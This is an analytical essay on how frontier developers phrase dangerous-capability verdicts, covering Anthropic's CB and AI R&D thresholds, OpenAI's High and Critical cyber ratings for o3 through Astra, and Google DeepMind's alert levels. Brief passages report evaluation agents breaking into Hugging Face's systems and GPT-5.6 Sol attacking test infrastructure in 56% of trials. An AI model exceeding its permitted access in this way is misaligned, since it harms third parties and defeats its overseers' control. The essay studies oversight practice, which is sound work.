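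They can also examine how the parts fit together. Anthropic bases the words "very unlikely" on four weaker arguments, which draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of such misalignment, and each argument cuts the odds to a third. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If all four depend on the same assumption, for instance that Anthropic's tests would notice a misaligned model, they may be worth little more than one argument, and the chance is 12.5%. (These numbers are invented, and Anthropic's arguments are probably somewhere between the two cases.)

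An overall assessment of "low" has no number attached, so two people can agree on the word and disagree tenfold about the probability. The rating may also stay the same when a new model is more dangerous but Anthropic has improved its monitoring, and a reader who sees only the rating won't know that anything has changed.

Anthropic has changed a rating in response to evidence at least once. On 1 September 2026, in its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it was more uncertain after recent disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody could have worked out beforehand how many incidents would change the rating, and readers still can't tell what would raise it above "low".

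Anthropic's overall assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a larger model that it held back from general release in spring 2026, depended heavily on private evidence. According to thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview was clearly above the earlier trend. Anthropic rejected one possible explanation, that AI had begun to speed up its research, after interviewing the people behind the advances, who said the models then available had not helped them significantly.

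Anthropic called these interviews its most direct evidence but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the advances were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. If the researchers remember correctly, the interviews are good evidence about how Anthropic made Mythos Preview, and a single researcher could have reversed the conclusion by crediting a model with a major idea. But the interviews can't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work. thezvi thinks the model's size explains much of the jump, but still counts the jump as a break in the trend.

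Anthropic also continued to survey its staff. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, most participants did not expect Mythos to become a full replacement for a junior researcher, but they were almost 50/50 on ambiguous tasks lasting a week. Staff had seen such tasks as one of the two main gaps in Opus 4.6.

Mythos then became the standard of comparison for smaller models. Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 to be similar to Opus 4.6 on the main risks, and it skipped some manual tests of Opus 4.8 because Mythos was more capable. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi warns that this could go wrong if a developer withholds a model because it is dangerous and then uses it to show that a weaker one needs no extra precautions. He doesn't think that happened here, since Anthropic's concern about Mythos was its cyber ability, where Opus 4.8 was well behind.

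Anthropic's policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company's wording still changed. In November 2025, it wrote that Opus 4.5 "does not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Three months later, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests, and Anthropic called the model's abilities potentially useful to attackers and defenders and added safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic saw "no indication" that Claude Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. How reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked, particularly since the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported.

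### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached

Anthropic's newer thresholds for chemical and biological weapons separate known weapons from novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can do the work of the rare experts whom Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing a novel weapon.

Anthropic wrote of Mythos 5.1, "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This is a positive finding on a question much like the one it had left open for Opus 4. Three weeks later, it wrote that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having these capabilities. This is closer to a precautionary designation, because Anthropic did not say it believes the model has them. The difference in wording doesn't affect users, because Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, the public version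 of Mythos 5.1.

The CB-2 verdicts depend heavily on how Anthropic defines the threshold. For novel weapons, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who might build them. In version 3.3 of the policy, Anthropic narrowed this to models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". thezvi notes that Anthropic described the change as a revision in the policy itself and as a clarification in the system card for Opus 4.8. He considers it a weakening, because a group trying to make a new pathogen faces many obstacles besides a shortage of world-class virologists.

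The new threshold is certainly harder to reach, because replacing a scarce expert is only one way a model can help significantly. A model that doubled the speed of an experienced team might have met the old description but would not meet the new one. Excluding such a model matters little if Anthropic is right that expertise is the limiting factor, but if several smaller obstacles matter together, the narrower threshold leaves out a real danger.

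Anthropic has applied the same dividing line since June 2026, when it placed Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the CB-1 side. For Opus 5 in July, it relied on the comparison with Mythos 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology and asks why Fable 5 should then need stricter biological classifiers. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and tended to over-engineer its solutions. If better prompts or supervision could correct these habits, the models would differ less, so a test with such corrections could have reversed the decision.

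Anthropic gave more specific reasons for its verdicts on later models but still published no cut-off. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It then decided that Opus 5.5 also fell short, because the two models differed only modestly and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. A model without those weaknesses would presumably have needed a new assessment, but Anthropic doesn't say in its summary whether fixing one of them would be enough to require it.

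The missing cut-off is easier to see in the results for a later model, Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes system card passages about an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a scientific task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the participants used the full 16 hours, or two working days, they worked about seven times as fast as that estimate. In the exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished in time without the model.

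But no submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The threshold is about replacing scarce experts, so poor scientific judgement is a good reason for a negative verdict, however much time the model saves. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't reach CB-2, but wants to know what higher number would have triggered that threshold. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether one feasibility score of 7 would have changed the verdict.

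### Has AI doubled the pace of AI development?

Anthropic's verdicts on its models' ability to do AI research became firmer after February 2026, even though the models improved. That month, it had described Opus 4.6 as in a "gray zone" near the AI R&D-4 threshold. In September, it wrote that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that Opus 5.5 "remains far from substituting" for them.

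A change in the comparison may partly explain this. In February, Anthropic asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, and in September about replacing its researchers and engineers in general. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among its policy changes. The September wording doesn't show that the doubts about Opus 4.6 were mistaken, because a model could do a junior researcher's job and still be far from replacing the whole research staff.

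In its September verdict on Opus 5.5, Anthropic also gave a number, writing that its internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" of development. A doubling would count against this verdict only if it lasted and AI had caused it. The number makes the claim easier to test than "low risk", but "sustained" and "AI-attributable" leave room for judgement. Suppose development runs at 2.4 times its former pace. If extra staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.3, AI accounts for about 1.85, which is below the threshold, but if they account for only 1.1, AI accounts for about 2.2, which is above it.

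"Do not show" is also weaker than "rule out". If Anthropic's measurements could not distinguish 1.5× from 2.5×, they would not show a doubling even if there was one. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had written that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends", which is even less specific about the size of the effect, because the trend itself may be accelerating.

Outside testing provides some check. METR tested both models, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names Frontier Design among the evaluators who tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic says the external findings were consistent with its own assessment. That is reassuring to the extent that the testers could have found evidence against the assessment, and to do so they would need data on Anthropic's internal progress as well as access to the model.

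The dispute over Mythos 5.2 shows how much a verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. thezvi accepts Anthropic's verdict on biology and tentatively accepts its "low" rating for misalignment, but rejects its conclusion that the model had not reached the threshold for accelerating AI research. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly up to 3. He thinks Anthropic could not confidently deny a significant acceleration after that report.

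METR's estimate was for a different internal model, although thezvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. If the same range applied to Mythos 5.2 and the threshold were still a doubling, the best estimate would be just below the threshold and the upper end well above it. Anthropic could then say under a demonstration rule that nobody had shown a doubling, but the exclusion rule it followed in May 2025 would have required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, as it did with Opus 4.

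## OpenAI's verdicts, from "on the cusp" to "cannot rule out"

Under the policy Anthropic applied to Opus 4, doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards. The main text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains no such rule, yet from July 2025 OpenAI repeatedly applied its High safeguards to models without having shown that the models needed them. In April, it had said that o3 did not reach High, although its tests had not ruled that out either.

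### High, Critical and the cases in between

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful security flaws and the writing of programs that exploit them.

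A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It meets what may be called the zero-day criterion if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It meets the novel-attack criterion if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

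For AI self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be developing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI states no standard of proof, so under the framework the group could require near certainty before it calls a model High, or act on a reasonable suspicion. OpenAI is more cautious about Critical, since it requires additional safeguards during development even for models it only forecasts will reach that level.

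### o3 and the meaning of "on the cusp"

The phrase "on the cusp" first appeared in OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published in early 2025 for a web-browsing tool built on a version of o3. At the time, OpenAI rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and could release only those rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. It rated deep research Medium because the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also said several tests "indicate our models are on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create such threats, a capability it would rate High.

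OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in its *o3 and o4-mini system card* of April 2025. By then it had removed the Low and Medium levels from its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 and o4-mini "do not reach the High threshold" in any area.

OpenAI supported the biology verdict with four tests. It reports most of o3's results only relative to the experts' scores, but Reed and colleagues give the exact figure for virology.

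| Test | Experts | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 40% (average) | 59% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, 108 open questions | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Between the two when it could browse and did not refuse, otherwise below both |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
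| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | None stated | Above 20% at every stage when it did not refuse |

OpenAI wrote that the test with long questions was "reaching saturation". The virology test was also of little use for separating safe models from dangerous ones, because even the older GPT-4o had beaten the experts' average. On the remaining two tests, o3 did worse than the consensus score, presumably what the experts achieved by pooling their answers.

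In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman objects that OpenAI never explains how it got from these results to "on the cusp", or which results would have changed its verdict. He thinks the scores suggest that o3 had dangerous abilities and certainly don't rule them out. He overstates the scores a little. He writes that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the experts on every test except the one with long questions, but it fell short of the consensus on two of them.

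His objection doesn't depend on this, however, because the High threshold is about helping novices. Someone with only basic training would gain a lot from an assistant that troubleshoots as well as a typical PhD scientist, even if a group of such scientists would do better. A score below the consensus is therefore poor evidence that o3 could not help a novice. Reed and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not specified what results would have shown its conclusion to be wrong.

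OpenAI could reply that answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through hands-on work. It said it was developing harder tests that would better reflect real-world risks. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this reply some support, but OpenAI didn't have the results in April 2025.

"On the cusp" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of its own results as "a lower bound for potential capabilities". Suppose the threshold for High is a score of 60 and a model scores 57 in testing. If 57 is a lower bound, the model's best score may well be above 60. The developer can then say that it has not shown the model to be High, or that it cannot rule this out, but it doesn't have good grounds for saying that the model does not reach High.

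Because OpenAI did not rate o3 High, it did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the document in which it justifies its protections, though it says it deployed "significant mitigations" anyway. OpenAI still placed o3 "below the High capability threshold" in June 2025, BGR reported.

OpenAI had better evidence for its negative verdict on o3's cyber abilities, but it again left out a number, the score that would have counted as success. It wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Given 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% of them, which is hard to interpret without a cut-off. Stein-Perlman makes the same complaint about deep research, citing a score of 70%. According to the system card's text, the released tool scored 70% with web browsing, which sometimes led it to published solutions, and 47% without browsing.

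The more convincing cyber test was a simulated network of a small online retailer, in which the model had to find its own way to sensitive data in cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each set-up. No model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan, and o3 succeeded only when given part of the solution code. The attack used known methods and one server didn't require a password, so the task was probably easier than attacking the "reasonably hardened targets" in the definition of High. o3's failure is therefore good evidence that it fell short of that part of the definition.

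Thirty failures rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 9.5% per attempt. A model with a 9.5% rate would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, the number OpenAI used in its measure. However, outside testing by the security company Pattern Labs was consistent with OpenAI's verdict. The model, o3, solved 16 of the company's 19 easy challenges, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help.

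### ChatGPT agent and the missing "definitive evidence"

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run commands on a computer and use a person's other accounts. In the system card, OpenAI said it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. It said it did "not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" create severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

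OpenAI lacked proof of uplift for novices. It did not say what proof it would have considered definitive, or how likely it thought the danger was.

According to Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI said the company couldn't "say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause such harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Barak was considering the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. Weighing both is a sensible reason to add safeguards before the evidence is conclusive.

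The same reasoning would have applied to o3. In April, OpenAI's tests didn't settle whether its models could help novices, and it published a negative verdict. In July, it again had no definitive answer, but it applied the High safeguards under the same version of the framework. ChatGPT agent may have been clearly more dangerous, since it could use more tools. OpenAI may also have found the cautious verdict easier to give once it had the safeguards ready, since in April it was still "intensifying" its investment in them. The two verdicts don't contain enough information to decide between these explanations.

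The safeguards included training the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and passing suspicious requests to experts for review. The framework also requires High security controls to protect the model itself. Stein-Perlman notes in *ChatGPT Agent* (2025) that OpenAI didn't say whether it had these controls in place, and thinks the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

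OpenAI repeated the sentence about definitive evidence when it released GPT-5. After that, it routinely treated new models as High capability in biology. In February 2026, it said only briefly that its new coding model was "being treated as High capability on biology", like other recent models. How OpenAI protected new models no longer depended on whether the earlier ones had really reached the threshold.

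### GPT-5.3-Codex and the move to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI was slower to change its verdicts on cybersecurity. The *GPT-5-Codex system card* says that the model, which OpenAI treated as High in biology, "does not reach our threshold for High capability in the Cyber domain". The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card* and *GPT-5.2-Codex system card* are less reassuring. They describe the models as "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High, and say that OpenAI expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". Like "on the cusp", this wording combines a negative verdict with a warning that it won't last. It indicates that the margin was shrinking but doesn't specify how far below the threshold the models were.

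The next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out on 5 February 2026 and was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI wrote, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold", but said it was taking a precautionary approach because "we cannot rule out the possibility that it may be ..." to reach it.

Unlike the sentence about ChatGPT agent, this one gives a reason for the precaution, and the reason takes the form of an exclusion rule. But the standard is almost impossible to apply consistently, because nearly any capable model would meet a condition that contains "possibility" and "may". GPT-5.2-Codex presumably would have met it too. OpenAI must have had a higher probability in mind but didn't publish it.

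The missing evidence was also different. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's blog post on the release said there was no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. Full automation is only one of the two ways a model can reach High. A model would also qualify if it automated the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, even if people had to run the rest of the attack.

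OpenAI responded with safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement against abusive users. In March, it extended the mitigations for High cyber capability to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

OpenAI soon blurred the distinction between treating a model as High and finding that it is High. On the day of the release, Fortune reports, chief executive Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", a positive finding that the system card had avoided. In August, OpenAI wrote that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". OpenAI may have had firmer evidence about Sol by then. But someone who read only the August statement would not know that OpenAI had been unsure whether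 the first model in this series of High ratings was High.

### What OpenAI learned about Astra in August 2026

OpenAI gave few reasons when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal evaluations from "the past few days" and on expert assessments. OpenAI had reached the conclusion the night before the announcement. It published no scores and, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, didn't specify which of the two criteria Astra might meet.

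Eleven days later, OpenAI still called its evidence preliminary, but it also wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". OpenAI had determined only that this was possible, though the word "determined" makes the statement sound like a finding.

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and this time it described some of the evidence:

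- On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that the model might have come across the solutions, so it built a version with 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. These had become public more recently. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way it found and used two zero-days.
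- In an assessment led by experts, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the computer.
- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

These exploits are much stronger evidence than a score on a set of hacking puzzles. The targets were real software, and at least some of the flaws were previously unknown, so the tests come close to what the zero-day criterion describes. They work as rule-in tests, since a model without the ability could hardly have produced the exploits.

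The examples still don't fully match the definition. The criterion requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, whereas the announcement describes exploit chains against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as many, or how much the experts helped. Its opening summary also replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", which allows for more help. OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't describe. The gap matters less for a positive verdict than it would for a negative one, because an error would lead to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones.

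### What each verdict changed

The August verdict changed how OpenAI worked on Astra. OpenAI put the model into isolated testing environments, restricted its access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also began to monitor every use of the model with tools, not only training and evaluations. Government agencies and selected outside safety organisations were to test the model.

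The verdict did not cause every pause that summer. In July, agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that a different unreleased model was responsible. After that incident, OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

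The September verdict was more alarming than the August one, but it came with wider access to Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability. The public had no access to the model then, and some internal work stopped. On 1 September, OpenAI believed that Astra had reached Critical capability, yet it announced that a release was coming soon. The release followed two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Access widened because the September announcement assessed risk as well as capability, and OpenAI now judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

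Most users therefore got a restricted model. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, though OpenAI planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these could include work unrelated to cybersecurity.

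The verdict on risk needs its own evidence. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a test of attempts to bypass its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the other layers of protection would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

OpenAI also gave Astra the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the original environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI didn't state the number of tests in its announcement, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate could still be. The result would also mean little if Astra recognised that the opportunity was a trap.

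### If OpenAI had needed to exclude the danger

An exclusion rule like Anthropic's in 2025 would have changed some of these decisions and left others as they were.

| Verdict | OpenAI's response | Response under an exclusion rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3, biology: does not reach High | Some safeguards, no Safeguards Report | Full High safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent, biology: treated as High | High safeguards | The same |
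| GPT-5.2-Codex, cyber: does not reach High | No High cyber safeguards | High safeguards, unless OpenAI could show that the model was far enough below |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber: treated as High | High safeguards | The same |
| Astra, cyber: cannot rule out Critical | Stricter controls and a partial pause | A full halt until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards |

The difference is largest for Astra because the framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that version 2 left those safeguards unspecified. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it was still planning the revision, and on 1 September it judged Astra by version 2's definitions.

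"Cannot rule out" did not trigger the halt, because OpenAI had not found that Astra had reached the threshold. When it later made that finding, it had already introduced new requirements, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Whether it complied with the halt rule depends on whether those requirements amount to the Critical standard that the framework had left unspecified. In its September announcement, OpenAI described many individual measures but did not set out such a standard.

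A full halt might also have stopped the evaluations OpenAI needed to find out whether Astra was Critical. With a partial pause, OpenAI could move safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first and keep the riskier work on hold. This probably achieved much of what a strict exclusion rule would have, with fewer drawbacks.

But it depended on OpenAI's judgement, and the earlier verdicts show that similar doubts could lead to different decisions. An outsider could not have predicted from the framework that OpenAI would apply High safeguards to ChatGPT agent but none of the formal requirements to o3. A written exclusion rule would make such decisions easier to predict and criticise, particularly when a developer is in a hurry to release a model.

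OpenAI does use such a rule for its internal monitoring. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The framework specifies no burden of proof, deadline or consequence for a model "on the cusp" of High.

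## Verdicts by Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and independent evaluators

Google DeepMind sets an alert below each of its main capability thresholds, which gives it a formal category for models that OpenAI might have called "on the cusp". From mid-2025 to early 2026, it reported that four of its leading Gemini models had triggered the alert for cyberattacks without reaching the threshold.

### Alerts below the threshold

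Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level for cyberattacks has similar wording.

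Google tests at intervals, so a new model could cross a threshold between rounds. It therefore sets each alert low enough that if today's model stays below it, models developed before the next round are unlikely to reach the threshold. This works only if abilities grow in fairly small steps. For example, if the threshold corresponds to a score of 80 and the alert to 65, Google can wait until the next round to test again after a model scores 64, provided that no new model gains 16 points in the meantime.

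"Alert reached, level not reached" is more informative than a plain negative verdict because it places the model in a band just below the threshold. But the alerts are internal, so readers don't know how wide the band is.

In mid-2025, Google found Gemini 2.5 Pro below the weapons alert and judged that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the level itself. On 1 August, it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for a version that reasons at greater length. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the level, but later concluded that it had not. The forecast was therefore not wrong, but this doubt arose within a few months of Gemini 2.5 Pro being found below the alert, which suggests that the buffer between the alert and the level was thin.

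When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the capability level and draws up a response plan, usually with extra safeguards. If Google judges that the model is far from the level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if the alert went off too early, but it means that two models with the same verdict may have been tested against different thresholds.

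### What "consistently or completely" excludes

On weapons, Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". To reach Google's capability level at the time, a model had to give a poorly resourced person significant help with scientific protocols and substantially increase that person's ability to cause mass casualties.

Read strictly, the sentence would be false if the model either reliably gave people some help at the key stages or occasionally gave them everything they needed. On a looser reading, it would be false only if the model did both. Elsewhere in the same report, Google wrote that the model did not enable progress through "all" key steps. This version is even harder to falsify, because it would still be true if the model solved four bottlenecks out of five.

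A model that gave complete and correct instructions in three out of ten attempts at each of five stages would not be consistent, but someone who asked ten times about each stage would have an 87% chance of getting at least one complete and correct answer for all five. The best argument for using the word "consistently" is that a novice couldn't tell the three good answers from the seven bad ones. A more experienced user might be able to, so the verdict depends on the user's experience.

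To get from this sentence to its verdict, Google also had to assume that the remaining bottlenecks would stop most attackers despite the model's help. The level was about a substantial increase in ability, which a model might provide without getting anyone through every stage. Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "incremental uplift" beyond internet search and potentially lowered barriers at several stages.

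To make the verdict testable, Google would have to name the stages, at least to outside auditors, and set a threshold in advance. For example, it could have said that the verdict would not hold if experts judged the instructions for every stage complete in more than half of attempts. Instead, its experts assessed the open-ended answers qualitatively, and it published no human baselines.

In cybersecurity, the same word made the evidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro's limits sound weaker than it was. Google wrote that the model could not "consistently" complete roughly half of its medium and hard challenges. But Google counted a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeded, and it usually ran at least ten attempts. On the newer of Google's two test sets, the model solved 20 of 40 such challenges and failed every attempt at the other 20.

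### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

| Model | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | Below the alert | Alert reached, level not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached, level at first not ruled out, later "not met" | Alert reached, level not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Below the alert | Alert reached, level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Below the alert | Alert reached, level not reached |
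| Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level (biology) | Cannot rule out "approaching" the level |

Google announced an answer to the open question of whether Deep Think had reached a critical capability level (CCL), writing that "subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met." It did not describe the analysis alongside that statement. Anthropic apparently never announced an answer to the open question about Claude Opus 4.

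The test scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous than Deep Think, despite the difference in the weapons column. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on one set of LAB-Bench questions, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test showed no significant change. But Google had changed its framework in September 2025, replacing the old definition of the level with the current one about expected harm, which it considers better calibrated to the real world. The old alert may well have been too sensitive, but Google switched it off without any sign that the new model was weaker. It kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

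Google cited several kinds of evidence for its verdict on Gemini 3 Pro. Experts who tried to get help with detailed attack scenarios found that the model mostly saved time by summarising public information. On nuclear weapons, its answers were generally accurate and actionable, but contained little that was not already on the web. Google also listed preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, apparently the one by Hong and colleagues, among results that "do not show evidence" of uplift from Gemini 3 Pro. It acknowledged that the participants had used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. If it was the same trial, its final results did not rule out that even the older models doubled participants' success.

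Google DeepMind's wording became less reassuring from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its verdict stayed the same. It described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable" and said the model "generally" failed to give novel or sufficiently complete instructions. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the newer model's information as "highly accurate and actionable" but reports that it "still fails" to give such instructions for critical stages.

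The newer sentence is hard to falsify because "sufficiently complete" only means complete enough to "significantly enhance" what an attacker can do, which restates the threshold without defining it. Novelty is also a poor test for novices, who may benefit a great deal from a clear explanation of published methods and gain little from an original idea.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's older cyberattack tests, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, from scouting a network to exploiting several flaws in turn. The model completed none of them, and Google wrote that this "confirmed" it was below the level.

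"Confirmed" is too strong, because these challenges are better at showing that a model has reached Google's level than at showing that it hasn't. The level is about how much a model helps attackers. A model that did nine tenths of each attack and needed a person for the rest would also score zero, yet it might greatly cut the cost of an attack. Google itself considers partial automation a route to cheaper attacks. A count of the stages the model completed would have been better evidence. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks and the model failed all of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such attacks it could complete would still be about 21%.

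Google relied on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, to assess AI research ability. It argued that a model was unlikely to speed up AI progress much "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". Gemini 3 Pro then averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, where a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google found both models below the alert threshold.

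A score of 1.27 doesn't prove that a model can automate research, because the tasks take hours rather than months, and for most of them Google scored Gemini 3 Pro on the best of 16 two-hour attempts. But the score is above the human reference, so Google's original argument that scores were "low" no longer held. A verdict could still rest on the gap between such tasks and real research, which RE-Bench doesn't measure.

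### "Approaching" a threshold

Google's most recent wording, for Gemini 4 Argon, is also its most complicated. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the model's safeguards on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google's verdict that "we cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". These are the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a lower one for stealth and situational awareness.

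In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had already set out a fairly clear exclusion rule. If it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a level, it would designate the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and apply safeguards accordingly. The Argon sentence uses "approaching", which is weaker than "being at". Taken literally, it allows that the model is near the level but leaves unclear whether Google has ruled out that it is already there.

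The word "approaching" also overlaps with the purpose of the alerts, which were meant to show that a model was getting close, so a reader can't tell from the sentence whether Argon is in the same band as Gemini 3.1 Pro or above it. Google's explanation suggests that it is above, since it describes a "significant step up" in ability and new safeguards in response. The word "unmitigated" makes clear that the verdict is about the model's ability without safeguards, which is an improvement on statements that mix ability with risk.

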